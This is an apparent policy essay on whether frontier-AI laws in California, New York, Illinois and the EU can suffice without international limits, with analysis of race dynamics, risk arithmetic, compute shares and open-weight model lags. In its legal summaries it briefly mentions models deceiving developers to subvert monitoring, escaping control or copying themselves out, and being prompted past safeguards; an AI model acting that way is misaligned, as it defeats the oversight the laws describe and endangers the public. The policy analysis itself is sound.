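# Whether National AI Rules Can Be Enough Without International Limits if Advanced AI Arrives Soon

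## What national AI rules require and what no country has yet agreed to

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) passed laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These laws mostly require disclosure. Developers must publish or file a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe the results of their own tests, and report serious incidents to officials.

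Measures of this kind are transparency rules. They require companies to disclose information, and usually protect employees who raise an alarm, but do not limit what a company may build. They are one type of national rule, which here means a binding requirement that a single country, or a state within it, can impose on developers under its jurisdiction without waiting for other countries. (The EU counts as one country here because its members share the AI Act.) International limits would be restrictions on AI development that two or more countries accept together, with some way for each to check that the others comply.

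The difference matters most to people with short timelines, who think AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive within about one to five years. If they are right, governments have little time to act, and a rule that binds only some developers may do little about the rest. A person can consistently believe that national rules are worth having and that they are not enough to prevent a global catastrophe. Both judgments depend on what the rules contain.

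### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the first American law of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, 2025). The act took effect on January 1, 2026.

The statute, reproduced in the AI-law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. Few models exceeded the computing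 threshold when the law passed. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, cited outside estimates that put recent models from OpenAI and xAI above it, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon.

Nearly every duty in the act refers to "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

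A large developer must first publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for handling such risks. The statute lists ten subjects for the plan, including the capability levels at which the company would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, and the security of unreleased model weights (the trained numerical parameters that in effect are the model). The company sets its own standards, but breaking its framework violates state law. It can loosen the framework without official approval and must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

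Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would harm their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

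The act requires that report only when a company deploys a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party. A company that keeps a model in-house and uses it for AI research does not have to publish one. This could have been a large gap, because AI able to replace human researchers would plausibly be used first inside the laboratory that built it, but the act partly closes it. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. Those summaries are confidential, and the act gives the office no power to halt the work they describe.

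Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. Where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
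- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Singer and Phillips-Robins rightly call this a high bar. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be a reportable incident under SB 53. Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is harmed.

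The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The act requires all frontier developers to report incidents, although Singer and Phillips-Robins describe this as a duty of large developers. The civil penalty applies only to large developers, so a small company with a very large model must report incidents but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't.

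### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a more demanding bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the result "closely tracks" California's law, with additions on incident response, ownership disclosure, penalties and oversight. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. The main practical difference is New York's shorter reporting deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. New York also creates an office within its Department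 of Financial Services, paid for by the large developers, to administer the law.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed S.B. 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is the only one of the three state laws that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor examines whether the company has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the findings within 30 days. The Senate's version of the bill, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other and entitles the auditor to see unredacted documents. The audit is a real check on whether companies do what they have promised, but it doesn't assess whether a model is safe to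 build, because the auditor measures the company against the statute and the company's own framework. The act is not yet in effect, and the audits start in 2028.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted at the European Commission's request, sets out one way to meet the duties, which are binding whether or not a provider signs the code. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed it would cover five to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

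Signatories report mainly to the EU's AI Office, which regulates these models, rather than to the public. Under the Future of Life Institute's text of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must give the AI Office a detailed report on each model, normally unredacted, by the time the model reaches the market. The report covers test results, sample outputs, the company's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, and a high-level description of its plans for developing the model over the next six months. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. No American state requires such a forecast.

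Deadlines for reporting an incident depend on its severity. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit group, says they range from two to 15 days, with a final report due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The law firm BCLP lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The breach category appears to cover the theft of model weights that California's definition leaves out.

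| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois S.B. 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Voluntary code; AI Act duties since August 2, 2025, enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 (presumption) |
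| Revenue line for heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None; simpler compliance for smaller firms |
| Outside review | Optional; developer discloses its extent | Optional; developer discloses its extent | Annual independent audit | External evaluators, or a justification for going without |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
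| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Europe's fines are far larger. Under the formula in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined €1.5 billion. The AI Office can also demand access to a model, require safeguards, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Its officials say they turn first to technical talks with companies, and these powers had been in force for only four months by December 2026.

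### What the laws leave alone

None of the four limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a developer may move from one model to the next. Under the state laws, a company could train as powerful a model as it could afford, provided it followed its own framework and completed the required paperwork. The EU code comes closest to a stopping rule. A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again. But the signatory defines the risk tiers and decides whether the risks are acceptable. The AI Office can dispute that decision, but its strongest remedy is to take the product off the European market, which would not by itself stop the company from training its next model in the United States.

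Legislators considered stronger measures. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act included outside evaluations, but the final versions did not. The state proposals that became law were modest and resembled what leading companies already did.

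The other gap is geographic reach. New York's act applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The EU's duties apply to models on the EU market. California's act has no such clause, but its attorney general still has to bring the developer before a court to enforce it. These rules therefore cover a foreign company that wants American or European customers, but not a laboratory abroad that trains its models at home and sells nothing in these places.

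Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in October 2025 that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, escaped California's rules because they fell below its compute threshold. Yet the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack, or to prompt past their safeguards, than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The rules also largely exclude governments. New York's act limits frontier developers to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, so a laboratory run directly by a government would probably not qualify.

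### The federal position in the United States

Congress has not passed a similar law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) observed in July that the three states had created "essentially a national framework" without federal action, and accounts of federal policy from the following autumn still describe executive measures rather than a statute. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws with a single light-touch federal law, and in December 2025 it set up a task force to challenge them in court. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so the existing American rules could shrink.

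The administration's approach shifted in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly explored having the government review the most capable models before release. On May 21, President Trump declined to sign one version of an order, and PBS News quotes him worrying that it might "get in the way" of the American lead over China.

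The executive order President Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary arrangement. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies are to devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that the order encourages this access without requiring it, and expressly states that it is not meant to create a licensing regime.

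Ten days later, on June 12, the government went beyond voluntary measures and issued an export-control directive. According to CSIS, it blocked people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models, and they returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes the episode and regards the outcome as de facto licensing. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

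The June directive is the best evidence so far that the US government can use its existing powers to take a frontier model out of use within days. It is weaker evidence that the government can limit development, because it governed who could use two finished models, lasted 19 days, and did not prevent Anthropic from training a successor. Other companies and countries also cannot easily tell what would trigger another directive. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

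No international agreement limits the development of frontier models. In May 2024, twenty leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledging to write safety frameworks much like those the state laws now require, but the pledges are voluntary and come from companies rather than national governments.

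## The argument that national rules cannot be enough

A law stops at a border, and some of the disasters that people fear from AI would not. This is the root of the argument that national rules cannot be enough. It would apply even to laws much stricter than California's or the EU's, because it concerns whom a law can reach. It has five premises:

1. A catastrophe caused by AI built in any one country could harm people everywhere.
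2. Developers outside the country that makes the rules can build AI capable of causing such a catastrophe soon after that country's own developers do, or before them.
3. National rules do not bind those foreign developers.
4. The foreign developers will keep racing, which means developing as fast as possible, at some cost in safety, for fear that a rival will get there first.
5. If timelines are short, nothing slower, such as imitation by other governments or a treaty, will change this in time.

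If all five are true, national rules do not prevent a global catastrophe.

The argument that national rules cannot be enough applies only to harms that cross borders. People who worry about catastrophe rarely dispute that AI built in one country could harm people everywhere. A pathogen designed with AI's help could spread around the world, and so could an AI system that copied itself out of its developer's control. But an autonomous cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage in one city could meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk without hurting anyone abroad.

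Whether foreign developers can soon build equally dangerous AI depends partly on their lag, meaning how many months their best models trail the world's best. It also depends on how much they rely on the leader's models, research or chips to make progress. A rival that advances mostly by imitating the leader would slow down when the leader did.

A country's rules have almost no legal force over foreign developers. A laboratory that trains and uses its models only in China is outside their jurisdiction, though it could face similar rules if its own government copied them.

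The claim that rivals will keep racing is a prediction that depends on what they stand to gain, what they believe about each other, and who counts as the rival. Gold pointed out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (September 2026) that President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with the stance of China's leader, Xi Jinping. To an official in Beijing or Brussels, the foreign developers who won't slow down are largely American.

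The last premise is about timing, because laws usually take years to spread and treaties usually take years to form. Someone who expects AI to need two more decades to replace human researchers can accept the rest of the argument and still reject its conclusion, but anyone who expects this in 2027 or 2028 has to ask which of the slower effects could happen by then.

### Who makes the argument

The largest group to endorse much of this reasoning works at the companies that the rules cover. On July 28, 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller firms published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the newsletter writer thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to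 understand or control the systems. They say that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

The signatories want the option of a pause but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

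*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a list of the statement's signatories that a GitHub user saved on the first day, has 1,134 entries, of which 267 are anonymous and nearly half are from Anthropic. The count had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. By a tally that thezvi quotes, the early signatories made up about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division, so they are hardly representative. But they include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

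These people know first-hand the pressure their own companies are under, so their testimony on that point is good evidence. They know less about what the Chinese government or Chinese laboratories would do, since nearly all of them work for American firms. They also disagree with one another, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows from comments some left on the site. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

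Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, argued in one of those comments that national rules are worth having but are not enough. Wolfe would begin with stronger domestic transparency about training, internal use of models, the pace of progress, and risks and safeguards, because the public and policymakers need this information to make democratic decisions. But Wolfe wrote that "transparency alone won’t solve an international race". Wolfe wants governments to start building the means for verifiable international coordination now, because many experts think an intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop in which AI improves AI, is plausible within two years.

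Other signatories argued more strongly that international action is needed. Dawn Song of Meta wrote that no single laboratory or country can pace "a frontier everyone else is racing toward". Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can’t do this unless everyone does." Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom thezvi also quotes, disagrees with Reynolds-Haertle and thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

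Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, considers coordination among American laboratories feasible and perhaps straightforward, and sees a race with China as the much larger threat. If Zhao is right, a federal law binding every American developer could end the race among American companies without any foreign government's help, but the race between countries would remain. Song's remark is about controlling the speed of the whole frontier, which one country might fail to do while still making its own developers less dangerous.

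*International Governance*, a chapter in the AI safety textbook from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), also answers "no, not effectively" to the question of whether countries can simply regulate AI within their own borders. It gives three reasons. First, no country has a monopoly on AI development, so developers under laxer rules could still build dangerous systems. Second, the risks are global. Third, countries that fear falling behind may hesitate to pass strict rules, which could start a race to the bottom.

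Unlike the other two reasons, the fear of falling behind suggests that governments will not pass strong national rules. The global reach of the risk suggests that such rules would fail even if governments passed them. CeSIA softens its answer a few paragraphs later, noting that companies outside Europe may find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to keep two versions of a product.

Anthropic's position has moved in the same direction. The company backed the transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois but now considers that approach inadequate, The Decoder reports. It had said it preferred transparency because the risks were not yet clear enough for precise regulation. That reasoning supports stricter national rules once the risks are clearer, whether or not foreign developers exist. On September 12, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added the international argument.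 According to Garekar, in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), Amodei wrote that voluntary action by one company would not be enough, and called for safety standards coordinated among democratic governments and for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China.

### Enough for what?

National rules could be "enough" in at least three senses. They could lower the risk of catastrophe, lower it to a level that an informed public would accept, or prevent a catastrophe whatever developers in other countries do.

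The five premises, if true, show only that national rules cannot guarantee safety, because foreign developers could still cause a catastrophe. They don't show how large the danger from domestic developers is, or whether reducing it is worthwhile. National rules could still lower the total danger, just as a country that cleans up its own power stations will breathe less smoke even if some still drifts in from its neighbor.

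The premises don't settle whether national rules could bring the risk down to an acceptable level, which is probably what most people want to know. The answer depends on how much risk foreign developers create by themselves and how much risk people would tolerate. If foreign developers alone create more than people would tolerate, even perfect national rules are inadequate. If they create much less, good national rules might be enough for a while. The premise that foreign developers can build dangerous AI does not establish how likely they are to cause a disaster with it.

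A guarantee against anything others might do is also a very demanding standard. The kind of agreement between the United States and China that Ball has in mind would not meet it either, because a third country could stay out and either party could cheat. Rejecting national rules for this reason would mean rejecting most treaties too. Comparing how much risk national rules and treaties would each remove, and how soon, is more useful.

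The argument so far grants that national rules make developers at home safer, but some people doubt even that. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, criticized "Pacing the Frontier" as too soft. In the passages that thezvi reproduces, Soares asks how stronger oversight would solve the problem once AI systems begin improving themselves. On that view, transparency rules would do little about the worst risks even if there were only one country.

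### Total effort and the weakest link

Economists who study public goods have a way to judge how much one country's effort achieves when others make none. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying round island where each resident owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along that stretch of the shore. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so adding a meter to any other dike protects nobody.

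Many public goods are not like this. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies the distinction to relations between countries. The climate responds to total emissions, so a cut by any country helps a little, whatever the others do. Eradicating smallpox depended on the country that did worst, because the disease could return from the last place that harbored it. Barrett also has a category for goods that countries supply by holding back, such as not using nuclear weapons. International limits on AI would belong in that category. They share a weakness with the island's dikes, because one country that does not hold back can undo the good for everyone.

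The risk of an AI catastrophe could behave in either way, depending on why things go wrong.

Suppose that each developer runs its own separate risk. Thieves might steal one laboratory's model, while a model at another escapes because of an unrelated mistake. The chance that the world avoids catastrophe is then the chance that the first developer avoids one, multiplied by the chance that the second does, and so on. If *r₁* is the risk from developers at home and *r₂* the risk from those abroad, then

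total risk = 1 − (1 − *r₁*)(1 − *r₂*).

Any reduction in *r₁* lowers the total as long as *r₂* is below 100 percent and does not change. This is close to the climate case, where every contribution helps.

Now suppose the main uncertainty is how hard it is to keep very capable AI under control, and that this difficulty is the same for all developers. Each developer takes a certain amount of care and loses control if that care is insufficient. If the problem is easy, everyone succeeds. If it is moderately hard, the careful developers succeed but the careless ones fail, and one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is then the larger of *r₁* and *r₂*. Extra care at home lowers the total risk only if developers at home are the least careful, and only until they are as careful as the next worst.

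Real risks are probably a mixture of separate and shared ones. Theft, misuse and ordinary accidents look fairly separate from one developer to the next, while the difficulty of controlling AI that is more capable than people looks like an unknown that all developers share. So the more someone worries about loss of control, the more weight they should give to the least careful developer in the world.

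### An illustration with numbers

The figures below are invented to show how the arithmetic works, and the risks at home and abroad are assumed to be independent. In the first case, the home country's developers create a 15 percent risk of catastrophe over some period and foreign developers create a 5 percent risk. In the second case, the two percentages are swapped.

| | Home 15%, abroad 5% | Home 5%, abroad 15% |
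|---|---|---|
| Total risk without rules | 19.25% | 19.25% |
| Rules halve the home risk | 12.1% | 17.1% |
| Rules remove the home risk entirely | 5% | 15% |
| Home and foreign risks both halve | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Foreign risk at which halving the home risk gains nothing | 12.7% | 17.2% |

The total risk starts out the same in both cases, but identical rules remove about seven percentage points where most of the risk is at home and only about two where most of it is abroad. The five premises are equally true in both cases, so a government can't use them alone to work out whether its rules would reduce the risk a lot or very little. It also needs to know what share of the risk comes from developers it can reach. The United States may be closer to the left-hand column and the EU to the right-hand one, depending on how much of frontier AI development each governs.

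The same figures show that a country can lower its risk without making it acceptable. If people would tolerate a 10 percent risk, a country in the left-hand column could reach that level alone, but it would have to cut its home risk from 15 percent to about 5.3 percent. Halving it would not be enough. A country in the right-hand column could never reach that level alone, because the foreign risk by itself is 15 percent. If people would tolerate only a 1 percent risk, neither country could reach that level alone.

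The last row of the table covers leakage, a rise in risky activity abroad caused by restraint at home. Investment might move to another country, or a foreign rival might cut corners because it sees a chance to overtake. If most of the risk is at home, foreign risk would have to rise from 5 to 12.7 percent to cancel the benefit of halving the home risk. If most of the risk is abroad, a rise from 15 to 17.2 percent would be enough. Foreign risk could also fall. If other governments copied the rules with equal success, total risk would drop to 9.8 percent in both cases.

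The contrast is greater if the total risk depends only on the least careful developer. The total risk then starts at 15 percent whether the careless developers are at home or abroad. Halving the risk from home developers lowers the total to 7.5 percent if the careless ones are at home, but leaves it at 15 percent if they are abroad.

National rules also look weak when the risks are very high, even if the risks at home and abroad are independent. Soares describes experts as split between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilization at 2 to 20 percent and those who put it above 90 percent. If developers at home and abroad each create a 90 percent risk, the total risk is 99 percent, and halving the home risk lowers the total only to 94.5 percent. Someone who expects risks that high can reasonably think national rules do little, while someone who puts each risk at a few percent can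 reasonably think they are a large part of the solution. Much of the disagreement about national rules may be a disagreement about how dangerous the technology is.

### The opposite conclusion

Some people who agree that rivals will not stop conclude that the United States should not restrain its own developers. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argued that international agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" and that it would be foolish for the United States to "tie its own hands". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, applied the same reasoning to domestic law in August 2026, writing that a federal AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). President Trump's version of the argument, quoted by Garekar, was "Whoever wins AI, wins." The Speaker of the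 House, Mike Johnson, said in September that no moratorium was possible without losing the edge to China, according to a Reuters report relayed in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026).

This does not follow from the five premises. If domestic rules remove some risk and foreign risk stays the same, total risk falls, however determined the rivals are. To conclude that the rules are harmful, one must also assume that they slow domestic developers enough to matter, and that losing ground adds more risk than the rules remove. In the illustration, the rise in foreign risk would have to exceed the level in the last row of the table.

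Several people who reach this conclusion also reject the idea that AI could cause a global catastrophe, or give it little weight. McBride and Thierer cite research suggesting that AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Trump has called the industry's warnings "a hoax". If there is no catastrophe to prevent, safety rules are mostly a burden, and rivals' behavior only adds to it. Anyone who believes in the danger has to consider that the winner of the race might cause the disaster.

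A more serious version of the objection draws on Hirshleifer's paper. Besides the weakest link, Hirshleifer described "best-shot" goods, for which only the single greatest effort counts. If one of many batteries shoots down an incoming missile, it doesn't matter that the rest missed. Someone might argue that AI safety works the same way. The first country to build very powerful AI could use it to defend everyone, or to impose rules on the rest, so the most important thing is that a responsible country gets there first. The argument that national rules are inadequate depends on the unstated assumption that this view is wrong, and that a careless developer who arrives second could still cause a catastrophe.

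*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), offers the fullest reply to the case for deregulating. Abiri calls that position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". Abiri argues that it assumes that a burst of unregulated speed would produce a lasting lead, that rules slow development enough to affect the race, and that reaching the frontier first would bring more security than hasty development takes away. Abiri considers all three assumptions false, but the evidence against them is uneven.

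Abiri argues that a lead in AI is unlikely to last, pointing to how quickly Chinese models caught up with American ones in 2024 and early 2025, on benchmarks that are now out of date, and to the spread of knowledge through published research, open models, leaks, and researchers who change jobs. This is a good reason to doubt that deregulation would give a country a permanent advantage, but it also supports the premise that foreign developers can build dangerous AI soon after the leaders do. The faster spread of capabilities reduces both what a country gains by abandoning its safety rules and how well those rules can protect it from AI built elsewhere. Abiri seems to accept this, and ends by calling for both domestic and multilateral oversight.

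The reply about slowness relies mostly on examples from other industries. Abiri notes that the US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992, and that a British program for testing financial products under supervision cut the time to approval by 40 percent. But these examples compare good regulation with worse regulation, so they don't show that a drug reaches patients sooner with a review than without one. Abiri's evidence from China is more relevant. Since 2023, Chinese developers of public generative AI services have had to pass security assessments, one of which delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. Chinese developers therefore face constraints too, though these differ from America's and include political censorship.

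The claim of a serious handicap is weak for the transparency rules now in force, because they require little that leading companies were not already doing. Amodei has made a similar reply to the charge that state regulation would give China the lead, noting that SB 53 covers only the largest companies. He runs one of those companies and supported the exemption for smaller ones. But a rule that barely delays developers also gives the world almost no extra time. The objection about falling behind would be much stronger if a government capped what its companies could build.

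On security, Abiri argues that an AI system nobody can control endangers the country that built it as much as its rivals, and that a rival need not win the race if it can steal or copy the winner's model. Both points are reasons to doubt that a responsible winner will protect everyone. But Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if even a year's superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. People who expect advanced AI soon think this could happen, because a country whose AI had begun to automate research might turn a lead of a few months into a much longer one. Abiri answers with precedents from nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology, where early regulation served the countries that adopted it. These precedents provide little evidence about AI that can automate research, because none of those technologies could do the research needed to improve itself.

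## How much of the frontier one country governs

American companies make the best AI models in the world, and most of the computers that train and run such models are in the United States. The most direct reply to the argument that national rules cannot be enough is that if one or two countries lead, their laws would cover most of the danger, and the lack of laws elsewhere would matter much less.

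One can measure how much of the frontier a country governs now by counting the frontier developers within its jurisdiction or by calculating its share of the world's computing power for AI. Neither measure shows how long national rules will protect anyone, because that depends on how far behind the best developer outside the jurisdiction is. If that developer is three months behind, then in about three months it will have the capabilities that only regulated companies have today, however large the regulated share is.

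### Developers and computing power

American companies make all of the highest-ranked public AI models. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All three developers have their headquarters in California, so a single state has jurisdiction over them.

The American share of the leading models falls as the list gets longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces an Artificial Analysis ranking from September 1 in which closed models held the first four places and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, held the next four. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so a list of eight is much less American than a list of three. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on a database of notable models from the research group Epoch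 AI, shows that the United States and China together account for nearly all of the estimated computing power used to train them. The two governments could therefore regulate almost all frontier development between them, but neither could do it alone. The EU has no developer near the top, so it has to govern the leading companies through its market.

Computing power is more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Five American companies own 71 percent of the world total. Counting by owner and leaving out smuggled chips, Epoch AI puts the Chinese share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by then, roughly a third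 of the country's total, though the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

A country's share of computing power is a poor guide to its share of frontier development, because most AI chips are used for other work. Epoch AI reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the leading laboratories use less than half of AI computing power, though it expects the shares of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow quickly.

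A small share of the world's AI chips can be enough to train a frontier model. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at best, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, about 32,000 H100s would reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Epoch's estimates imply that China has about 2 million H100 equivalents, so the run would use less than 2 percent of China's supply. A run ten times larger would use about 16 percent.

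China's shortage of chips is more likely to limit how many frontier developers it can support and how many copies of a model they can run at once. Epoch estimates that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Measured by computing power, the American share of the frontier could still grow.

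### How far behind the best outsiders are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of many benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

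The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the immediate danger is clearest. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI data analysis from October 2026, Barry finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the scores the best closed models reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models. Among broader estimates, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a lag of about eight months for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.

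| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, broad index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, broad index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
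| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, five fields | About 8 months |

Part of the spread comes from tests measuring different skills. Even within cybersecurity, a model can match the leaders at one task and trail far behind at another. In Z.ai's own results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of detecting software vulnerabilities, just above the 83.8 percent of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78 percent.

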